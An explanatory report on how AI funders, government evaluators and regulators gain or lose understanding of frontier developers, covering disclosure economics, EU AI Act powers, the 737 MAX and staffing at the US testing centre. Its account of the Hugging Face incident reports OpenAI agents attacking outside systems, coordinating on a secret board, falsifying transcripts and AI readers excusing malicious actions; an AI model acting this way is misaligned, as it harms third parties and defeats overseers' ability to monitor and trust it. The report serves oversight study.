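# How well do AI safety funders, government evaluators and regulators understand what they oversee?

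## Who funds, tests and regulates frontier AI, and what do they need to understand?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. These companies are called frontier developers. Outside bodies try to make their work safer. Foundations fund research on the risks, government institutes test the models, and regulators enforce rules on the companies. In this report, an overseer is any body that funds, tests or regulates AI work that other people do.

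An overseer nearly always knows less than the people it oversees. The developer's engineers trained the model, ran the tests and read the logs. The overseer arrives later, with fewer people, and sees what others chose or were legally required to show it. It is unclear how much this matters. Missing information, staff departures, pressure to move fast and the overseer's own interests could each limit what it understands, and it is also unclear which ways of organising oversight help.

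### Three kinds of overseer

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is an AI safety funder, which means it pays for work on reducing the risks from advanced AI. It directs the giving of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and in 2025 it also directed over $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It decides which projects to fund, how much to give and whether to renew. This gives it considerable power over organisations that depend on its grants, but none over frontier developers. Some of its money still goes to people who work closely on frontier AI. Its AI safety commitments for 2026 are on track to pass $1 billion, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which lists the laboratory Redwood Research as a grantee. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate how OpenAI's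 agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government evaluator, a public body that tests models but usually cannot block their release. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and reports on them to ministers and allied governments. It mostly decides what to test and what to say. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye explained in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

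UK AISI also cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on developers' goodwill. They point to September 2026, when, according to Politico, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that it was testing the latest generation of models, but he cautioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that those who rely on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

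Evaluators advise the people who make decisions about AI. In late November 2026, the institute's two directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham called for an international agreement and announced a Cabinet committee on AI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

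The EU AI Office is a regulator, with legal powers of a kind that UK AISI lacks. It belongs to the European Commission, has more than 125 staff, and enforces the rules of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. National authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the powers work like a ladder:

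- Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may request documents and further information from a developer. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can bring a fine.
- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk on the scale of the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the job and can request access as deep as the source code.
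- Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that the developer add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office started with its mildest step, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. One set dealt with safety, security and outside evaluation, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

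In November 2026 a House of Commons committee proposed a new AI regulator for Britain, with powers to pause risky training and prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator, a separate body, would enforce the result. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the plan. Ministers, UK AISI and the regulator would each need to understand something different about the same model.

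### What there is to understand

For a particular decision, an overseer needs contextual understanding as well as general knowledge of how AI works. Contextual understanding means knowing the system or project, how the organisation behind it works, where people will use the system, and what effects the overseer's own intervention will have.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells a government evaluator that its new model failed a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Here, failing means that the model could do it.

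The evaluator first has to find out how the company ran the test, including how many attempts the model got, which tools it had, and whether the safeguards were on. Without these details, "failed" could describe results as different as a model breaking in once in fifty attempts with its safeguards off and a model breaking in half the time with them on.

The evaluator also needs to know who at the company chose the pass mark, who could have ordered a rerun, who could have dismissed the first result as a glitch, and whether these people are also responsible for the launch date. This part of the case resembles real practice. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

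How a company releases a model matters just as much as what the model can do. If a model that can break into computer networks is available only through a monitored chat service, the company can cut off anyone who abuses it, but if anyone can download the model, nobody can reliably recall it once copies have spread.

Finally, an evaluator needs to understand how companies and customers might react to its advice, because without this, even an evaluator that knows everything about the model can make things worse. Suppose it recommends a three-month delay. The company might use the time to repair the safeguards. It might also keep using the model internally, where outsiders can't see it, lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, or decide that it shouldn't tell the evaluator about failed tests.

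A funder needs to understand the same four parts, but for a research project instead of a model: what the team is doing, who runs it, who will use the findings, and what the grant will change (for instance, whether it pulls good researchers away from something better). Not every decision requires all of this. The EU AI Office needs very little context to see that a company has published no summary of its training data, but it would need nearly all of it to order a model off the market.

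### Why the knowledge is hard to get

Economists call the basic difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal wants something done, and an agent does it, but the agent knows more about how the work went and has interests of its own. For example, a homeowner cannot see inside a finished wall, so if the builder skimped on insulation, the homeowner may not find out until winter, if at all. The usual remedies are to watch the agent more closely or to tie the agent's pay to a result both can see.

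AI oversight only partly fits this picture. A funder is fully a principal because it pays someone to do a job. A regulator hires no one, but acts for the public and relies on legal force. UK AISI can neither pay a developer nor give it orders, so it depends on the developer's consent. Only the funder can therefore tie pay to results, and it will struggle to find results in AI safety research that anyone can score before the grant runs out. The overseers also act on behalf of others. Coefficient Giving acts for its donors, UK AISI for ministers and the AI Office for the European public, and those donors, ministers and members of the public cannot easily tell whether their overseer is doing its job well.

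Some knowledge would not reach overseers even if nobody had anything to hide. Hayek (1945) made this argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He granted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that they would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is half idle, whose skill is going to waste and which ship has room in its hold. Almost everyone has some of this knowledge that nobody else has. It cannot reach a central office as statistics, because compiling them requires grouping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the decision may depend on those details. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

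A test score is a statistic in this sense. For example, an engineer testing a model on a set of hacking tasks might suspect that a tool was broken in half of the attempts. She might mention this in conversation, but a table showing that the model solved 30% of the tasks would probably leave it out.

Hayek's diagnosis therefore applies fairly well to oversight, but his remedy applies much less well. He could trust the "man on the spot" with decisions because prices gave that man information about the rest of the economy and a reason to respond to it. AI developers have no price that reflects the harm a bad release would do to everyone else. The developer is also the party being overseen, so leaving the decision entirely to it would mean giving up oversight. An overseer can still delegate internally, as Coefficient Giving has done by moving more decisions to the grantmakers with the most context.

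People tend to overlook Hayek's qualification that the man on the spot, who knows his own surroundings intimately, still needs information from beyond them. A developer likewise knows its own model but little about its rivals' unreleased models. The developer has the advantage on most questions about its own model, but UK AISI can know things that no single developer does because it tests models from several companies and works alongside the state's security services.

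### Three reasons why an overseer fails

Sometimes an overseer cannot get the information it needs. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, warn that developers may not always disclose what their internal-only models can do, which leaves the US government unsure how capable the most advanced AI is. They propose that the President use existing defence-production law to survey developers every quarter. Overseers who lack access need a legal right to request information, or a person inside the company who can inspect it.

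Overseers sometimes lack the skill or time to make sense of the information they receive. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. Uuk summarises an open letter that criticises the EU AI Act for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. More legal powers would not fix these shortages, but hiring more staff, paying them better and giving them more time might.

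Sometimes an overseer understands a problem but has reasons not to act or speak. An evaluator that depends on AI companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the office is responsible for promoting the adoption of AI as well as enforcing the rules. A funder that has backed a project for years would like it to have been a good idea. These motives alone are not evidence that anyone has acted on them. Where someone has, the remedy is to change who appoints the overseer, who pays it, or what it must publish.

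Confusing these three failures wastes money. Giving an office source code doesn't help if nobody there has time to read it, and doubling a body's staff does little if it isn't allowed to publish what they find. But the failures are hard to tell apart from outside. An evaluator may publish nothing because it never received the model, hasn't got round to testing it, or found something and kept quiet. One failure can also turn into another. An incentive problem becomes an access problem if an evaluator loses its voluntary access because of a harsh report.

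### How anyone could tell

Nobody appears to have directly measured how well AI overseers understand what they oversee. The closest studies concern other people. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports on AI by committees in US states. It acknowledges that it inferred policymakers' views from these documents, without interviews, because state officials are hard to recruit, and that the officials' personal views "remain unknown". *Lost in Translation* (2025) states that policymakers struggle to understand AI and tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who have developed it or invested in it. However, it compared government actions with citizens' responses and did not test what officials know.

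Overseers' understanding could in principle be tested directly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the public, asked three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, and classed anyone who got all three right as having high knowledge. Every employee of UK AISI would presumably pass, but they could do so without knowing how a developer ran a recent model evaluation. A quiz about that evaluation would require someone outside the company who already knew the answers.

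Researchers who study older kinds of oversight therefore rely on indirect evidence. They count the defects an inspector finds, the decisions a court or later review reverses, or the harm that follows an approval. Each of these measures can mislead. Courts can reverse decisions for reasons unrelated to how well the first official understood the facts. Harm from an approval may appear years later or, by luck, never, and harm from a needless delay is very hard to detect.

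Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This is good evidence that the institute's tests find real problems, but not that they find most of them. Judging that requires knowing roughly how many flaws exist, which two teams can estimate by searching independently and comparing their lists. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. If both teams tend to look in the same easy places, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low.

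Even a good measure would not explain why one overseer does better than another. Offices that lose many staff may also have the hardest cases, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect of hard cases for the effect of departures. A randomised trial avoids this problem by, for example, giving extra time to inspectors chosen at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Where random assignment is impossible, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some organisations but not for comparable others. Suppose a budget rule freezes hiring in some inspection offices but not in others. Before the freeze, both groups found ten defects per visit. A year later, the offices with the freeze find seven and the others find nine. The change in the other offices shows what would have happened without the freeze, so the effect of the freeze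 is (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 defects per visit. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the freeze, which researchers can make plausible but cannot prove.

Evidence of this quality comes from studies of bank examiners, drug reviewers, patent examiners, environmental auditors and science funders. The sources on AI bodies are mostly official documents, press reports and forum posts. The older findings apply only partly to AI oversight. Patent examiners handle many applications in a familiar form, whereas an AI evaluator sees a few important models a year, each different from the last. Bank examiners can require a bank to show its books, but UK AISI has no comparable power over AI developers. The direction of an effect is probably more likely to hold for AI than its size. If rushed reviewers at a drug agency miss more problems, rushed model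 testers probably do too, but the drug agency's figures can't reliably be used to estimate how many more.

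## What do AI developers know that their overseers do not?

A developer knows how it trained its models, how they performed in its own tests, which models it runs only in-house and what has gone wrong with them. It also has the computing power to repeat a test as often as it likes, which most overseers lack. Overseers' access varies. Some use the public product like any other customer, and a few have read internal records at a developer's office.

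### What each kind of access reveals

An outsider who only uses a model learns almost nothing about how the company trained it. In the EU, developers must publish a summary of the training content and keep technical documentation, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. A summary of training content leaves out most of what shapes a model's behaviour, such as which answers the company rewarded during training. Developers guard their training methods because rivals could copy them.

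Internal test results are a little easier to get at. Anyone with an account can test a released model, though only in the form the company sells, with the safeguards on. Some evaluators get more access. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also analysed the model's reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. But METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training, its expected capabilities and how the company had tried to bring those capabilities out. Even outsiders who run their own tests can't find out about a bad result that the company chose not to mention. A complete set of results may still mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

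Public use reveals nothing about models that a company keeps to itself, and such models can already do harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal-only research model was the main driver of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later said that it had never intended to release the model and had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Outside investigators could read logs of the model's actions but couldn't question it.

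Incidents leave their traces in company logs, so an outsider usually hears of one only if the victim notices or the company reports it.

Computing power is a different sort of gap, since an overseer without it knows exactly what it is missing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI supplied free. Few universities or small government offices could pay such a bill for a single investigation. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warned of a "tokenocracy" in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), meaning that only people with enough computing power can do the research that holds developers to account. (AI companies measure and bill use of their models in tokens, which are short pieces of text.)

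The deepest publicly known outside access to a developer's systems came in a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They found flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

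### When would a company disclose voluntarily?

A developer could close most of these gaps by telling its overseers what it knows. In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a reason to expect that it would. They studied sellers who can prove how good their product is, and who can withhold that proof but can't fake it.

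Suppose each AI model has a safety score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. Each company knows its own model's score and wants the overseer to think the model is as safe as possible. If no company published its score, the overseer would assume 0.5 for every model, so companies above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The silent companies would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and so on until only those with the lowest possible score had nothing to gain. The overseer can therefore assume that any silent company has the lowest score, and it learns every model's score without a law requiring companies to publish.

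Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed why this can fail. In his model, a company doesn't always have evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has no evidence or is withholding it.

Keep the same spread of safety, but suppose that a company has evidence only half the time, whatever its model is really like. Companies with evidence publish if their score is above some threshold *t* and otherwise stay silent. The silent companies are then a mixture:

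- Half of all companies have no evidence. Their models average 1/2.
- A further share of *t*/2 have evidence that puts them below *t*. Their models average *t*/2.

The overseer can't separate them, so it credits every silent company with the average of the whole mixture:

(1/2 × 1/2 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (1/2 + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*))

A company exactly at the threshold does equally well whether it publishes or not, so *t* must equal this average. Multiplying out gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

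A company whose evidence puts its model at 0.3 will therefore say nothing, and the overseer will rate the model at 0.41. About 71% of companies stay silent, and 29% of those are hiding evidence. The rest have no evidence, and the overseer underrates their models, which average 0.5.

The threshold falls as companies become more likely to have evidence. The same calculation gives about 0.24 if they have it 90% of the time, and about 0.09 if they have it 99% of the time. This is a good argument for making developers run tests and keep records even if no official reads the results straight away, because a company can't credibly claim it never looked when everyone knows it must have the evidence.

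Dye's central assumption fits AI developers well, because they sometimes lack the information themselves. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, about a week after the attack had peaked, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. An overseer that had heard nothing from OpenAI on 15 July could not have told whether the company was unaware of the attack or concealing it, and in this case it seems to have been unaware.

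Other assumptions in these models fit AI oversight badly. Companies in the models can't lie, but METR had to take some of OpenAI's assertions on trust. Disclosure also does a company no harm in the models, whereas a real developer might give away a training method or hand evidence to someone who is suing it. The models also require an overseer that can act when a company stays silent. A buyer who suspects the worst can offer a lower price, and a funder can turn down a grant, but a regulator generally needs evidence before it can order anything.

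Companies in Dye's model also get their evidence by chance, whereas a developer chooses what to test. When disclosure is voluntary, that choice needn't make things worse, because a company can test in private and hide a bad result. If it has to report bad results, it may prefer not to test. Reporting duties therefore work better alongside a duty to test and monitor.

Voluntary disclosure should inform overseers best about well-known tests that everyone expects a developer to run, because outsiders would notice a missing score. It should work worst for incidents and internal models, because outsiders don't know to ask about them.

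### What the FAA knew about the Boeing 737 MAX

An overseer can also lack information that some of its own staff have. This happened to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose back down. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could now force the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing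 346 people in total.

A committee of the US House of Representatives found, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator test in which MCAS activated unexpectedly. The Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond, and he called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

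The 2016 change did reach the FAA, but only parts of it. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General established in 2020 that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, while key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said that they didn't. The training group had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing that it worked only in rare high-speed conditions. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. Other Boeing employees had meanwhile told a different part of the FAA about the software's wider scope. (Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.)

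Delegation made it even harder for the FAA to see the whole design. The agency let Boeing employees approve much of it on its behalf, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that disconnected groups had each received only fragments of information about MCAS, which made it difficult for anyone to recognise what the system could do. The panel thought that technical staff who knew all the details would probably have demanded closer scrutiny.

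The FAA had more power than any AI overseer has today. It could demand documents, and no airline could fly the plane without its approval. More access alone would probably not have prevented its failure, because nobody at the agency had the job of knowing what the whole system did after its last change. AI oversight could easily develop the same weakness. In the EU, the AI Office oversees models and national authorities oversee most of the products that other companies build on them. If a company gave an already tested model permission to send emails or spend money, the AI Office and the national authorities might each see this as a small change in the other's area.

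### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had an unusual opportunity to reconstruct an AI incident when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the terms of the investigation.

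OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It gave the researchers about 285 transcripts (logs of an agent's actions and reasoning), which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These covered every agent that a simple search linked to the secret message board where the agents had coordinated the attack. By the end, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They estimate that their transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week.

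The extra visits improved the METR researchers' understanding of the incident. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that their view had "changed in big ways" over the six days. They did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the final day. Until the third visit, they had believed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, meant a stage of some project, but it was an agent's name. A report based on the original two days would presumably have got this wrong, along with anything that depended on it.

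Some of the limits came from OpenAI's terms. The company set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These terms excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour during training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of the company's safeguards and planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of what went on, and arguably not the most important parts.

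The volume of material was another limit. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents read them, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent did not say explicitly that an action was plainly malicious, and a second excused the action because other agents had approved it. METR could not rule out that its AI readers had lied. The attacking agents had also falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the researchers found were small and obvious.

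OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. METR kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report pointed out. METR took no fee and stands by its findings, but it acknowledged that its judgement calls during drafting and editing were affected by wanting to keep good relations with developers and to avoid discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again.

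The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did during one week in July, but it can't show whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem, because nobody asked the researchers to check.

### What the law can force out

METR got access because OpenAI invited it. Until recently, European regulators were in much the same position. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how the European Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic the Commission still had no access to Claude Mythos, which UK AISI had already tested.

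Since August the AI Office has been able to require companies to provide information. A formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the office wants and a deadline, according to Mondaq. In Dye's terms, such a request makes silence much riskier. A company with a bad test result can no longer keep quiet and hope to pass for one that never ran the test, because a misleading answer can bring a fine.

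The first results show how slow this can be. The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August and turned to the summer's incidents in the autumn, after judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. (This last detail comes from Euronews via Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which is a weak source.) On 6 November, nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack, the office sent both companies more specific questions, though these were still very basic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

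Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, explained the reason in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. A right to ask questions is less useful to a regulator that doesn't know what has happened, and it can't produce evidence that the company never collected.

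The replies arrived on 24 November. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesman said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. One legal question is how far the Act applies to research that companies do before they put a model on the market. The Act has exemptions for such research, but Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

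The AI Office needs somewhere safe to run a model if it is to do its own evaluation under Article 92. The Commission says it is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests would help the office check doubtful capability claims, but they would do less to uncover past incidents, for which it needs logs.

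Incident reporting is supposed to tell regulators about problems they wouldn't know to ask about. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. But the Act's definition covers deaths and serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI products, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition might not cover hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company's servers.

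The Commission's guidelines broaden the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. An incident that involved only unreleased models might not have to be reported at all.

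California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) has a similar gap. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When an incident qualifies, the company can satisfy the law with little more than a date and a "short and plain" description. LawAI recommends requiring companies to report a list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It would also require companies to have reasonable means of detecting incidents, so that they would no longer benefit from not looking for them.

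All these duties still rely on the company to report itself, but employees can also report suspected breaches to the AI Office in confidence through its whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The AI Act also applies the EU's general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers. That ban probably does little for an engineer in San Francisco, whose job falls under American law. SB 53 protects some of those engineers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, so a colleague on another team who sees the logs may not qualify.

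Some evidence from other industries suggests that insiders are worth protecting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, auditors 10%, and the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, 7%. The study could count only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, and AI incidents may be harder to recognise than false accounts. Still, an employee knows whether a test result exists, which Dye's overseer can't tell.

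### More documents than anyone can read

These remedies all produce more documents for someone to read. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that too much information can defeat a regulator as surely as too little. She was writing about how US agencies make rules. Companies can send an agency as much material as they like, and the agency has to deal with it because a court may strike down a rule if officials ignored an important comment. Sending too much takes companies little effort, but it takes up a great deal of the agency staff's time and drives away the public-interest groups that might have checked the industry's claims. In what Wagner calls "information capture", whoever can produce the most material gains control over the decision, even without hiding anything.

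AI developers could overwhelm an oversight office with information without intending to. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Reuters' sources said OpenAI's own staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from the company's evaluations. In METR's investigation, the AI readers alone wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis about one week of one incident. The AI Office's small staff has been receiving replies from every leading developer since August. AI tools can help the staff search such material, but METR's experience is a reason not to trust the tools' summaries.

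Wagner's argument doesn't fully apply to the AI Office. An agency writing a rule has to accept whatever people submit, whereas the AI Office chooses its own questions and needn't respond to every page of the answer. More records can also help a lot if the reader knows how to use them. METR's researchers understood the incident better with 1,300 transcripts than with 285, partly because the larger set followed a simple rule that they could check.

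The AI Office would probably gain most from a short, standard record of every incident, with the date, the models involved, who was affected and what the company changed afterwards. Such records would have answered most of Virkkunen's November questions in a few pages. They are useful only if the underlying logs still exist, and LawAI proposes that California require developers to preserve the evidence of an incident for five years. An office with few staff to read them could then start with the short records and request the full ones when an entry looked wrong.

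## Does losing staff reduce what an overseer understands?

Records help an overseer only if its staff know how to read them. An experienced evaluator remembers which tools broke in a developer's last round of tests and who at the company gives straight answers. Offices write down little of this, so much of it is lost when she leaves. AI changes quickly, though, and her replacement may know things that she never had time to learn.

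Most of the publicly recorded departures from the US government's AI testing centre were by directors, and its technical work continued without them. The centre is therefore a less clear case of an overseer losing its staff than it looks.

### Directors came and went at the US testing centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left on 5 February 2025 after a year in the post, just over two weeks after President Trump took office. She had overseen the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation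 (CAISI).

In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Slashdot (2026). The Post's sources said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration, and that some senior White House figures hadn't known about his selection. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports instead that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose someone else. On either account, he wasn't there long enough for the centre to lose anything he had learned in the job, but it missed out on his recent knowledge of how two frontier developers work.

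His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent head on 8 November, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In late November, NIST's web page under the centre's newest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed no director either.

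It has also become less clear whom the centre's senior staff work for. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that the administration was planning to move three of them to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office. It's unclear whether the three have physically moved. If they have, the government still has their knowledge, but the testers who remain at the centre may find it harder to use.

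### Most of the planned dismissals never happened

In February 2025, planned cuts seemed likely to affect NIST's technical staff far more than its leadership. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that the cut would gut the AI Safety Institute. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) put NIST's workforce at roughly 3,400, so the plan would have removed about one in seven employees. It targeted probationary employees, who are usually in the first year or two of a federal job and are easier to dismiss. The institute was especially exposed because it was only 15 months old.

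The actual cut was much smaller. On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, 42 of whom worked on the programme that subsidises American chip factories. None of the 73 were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same totals.

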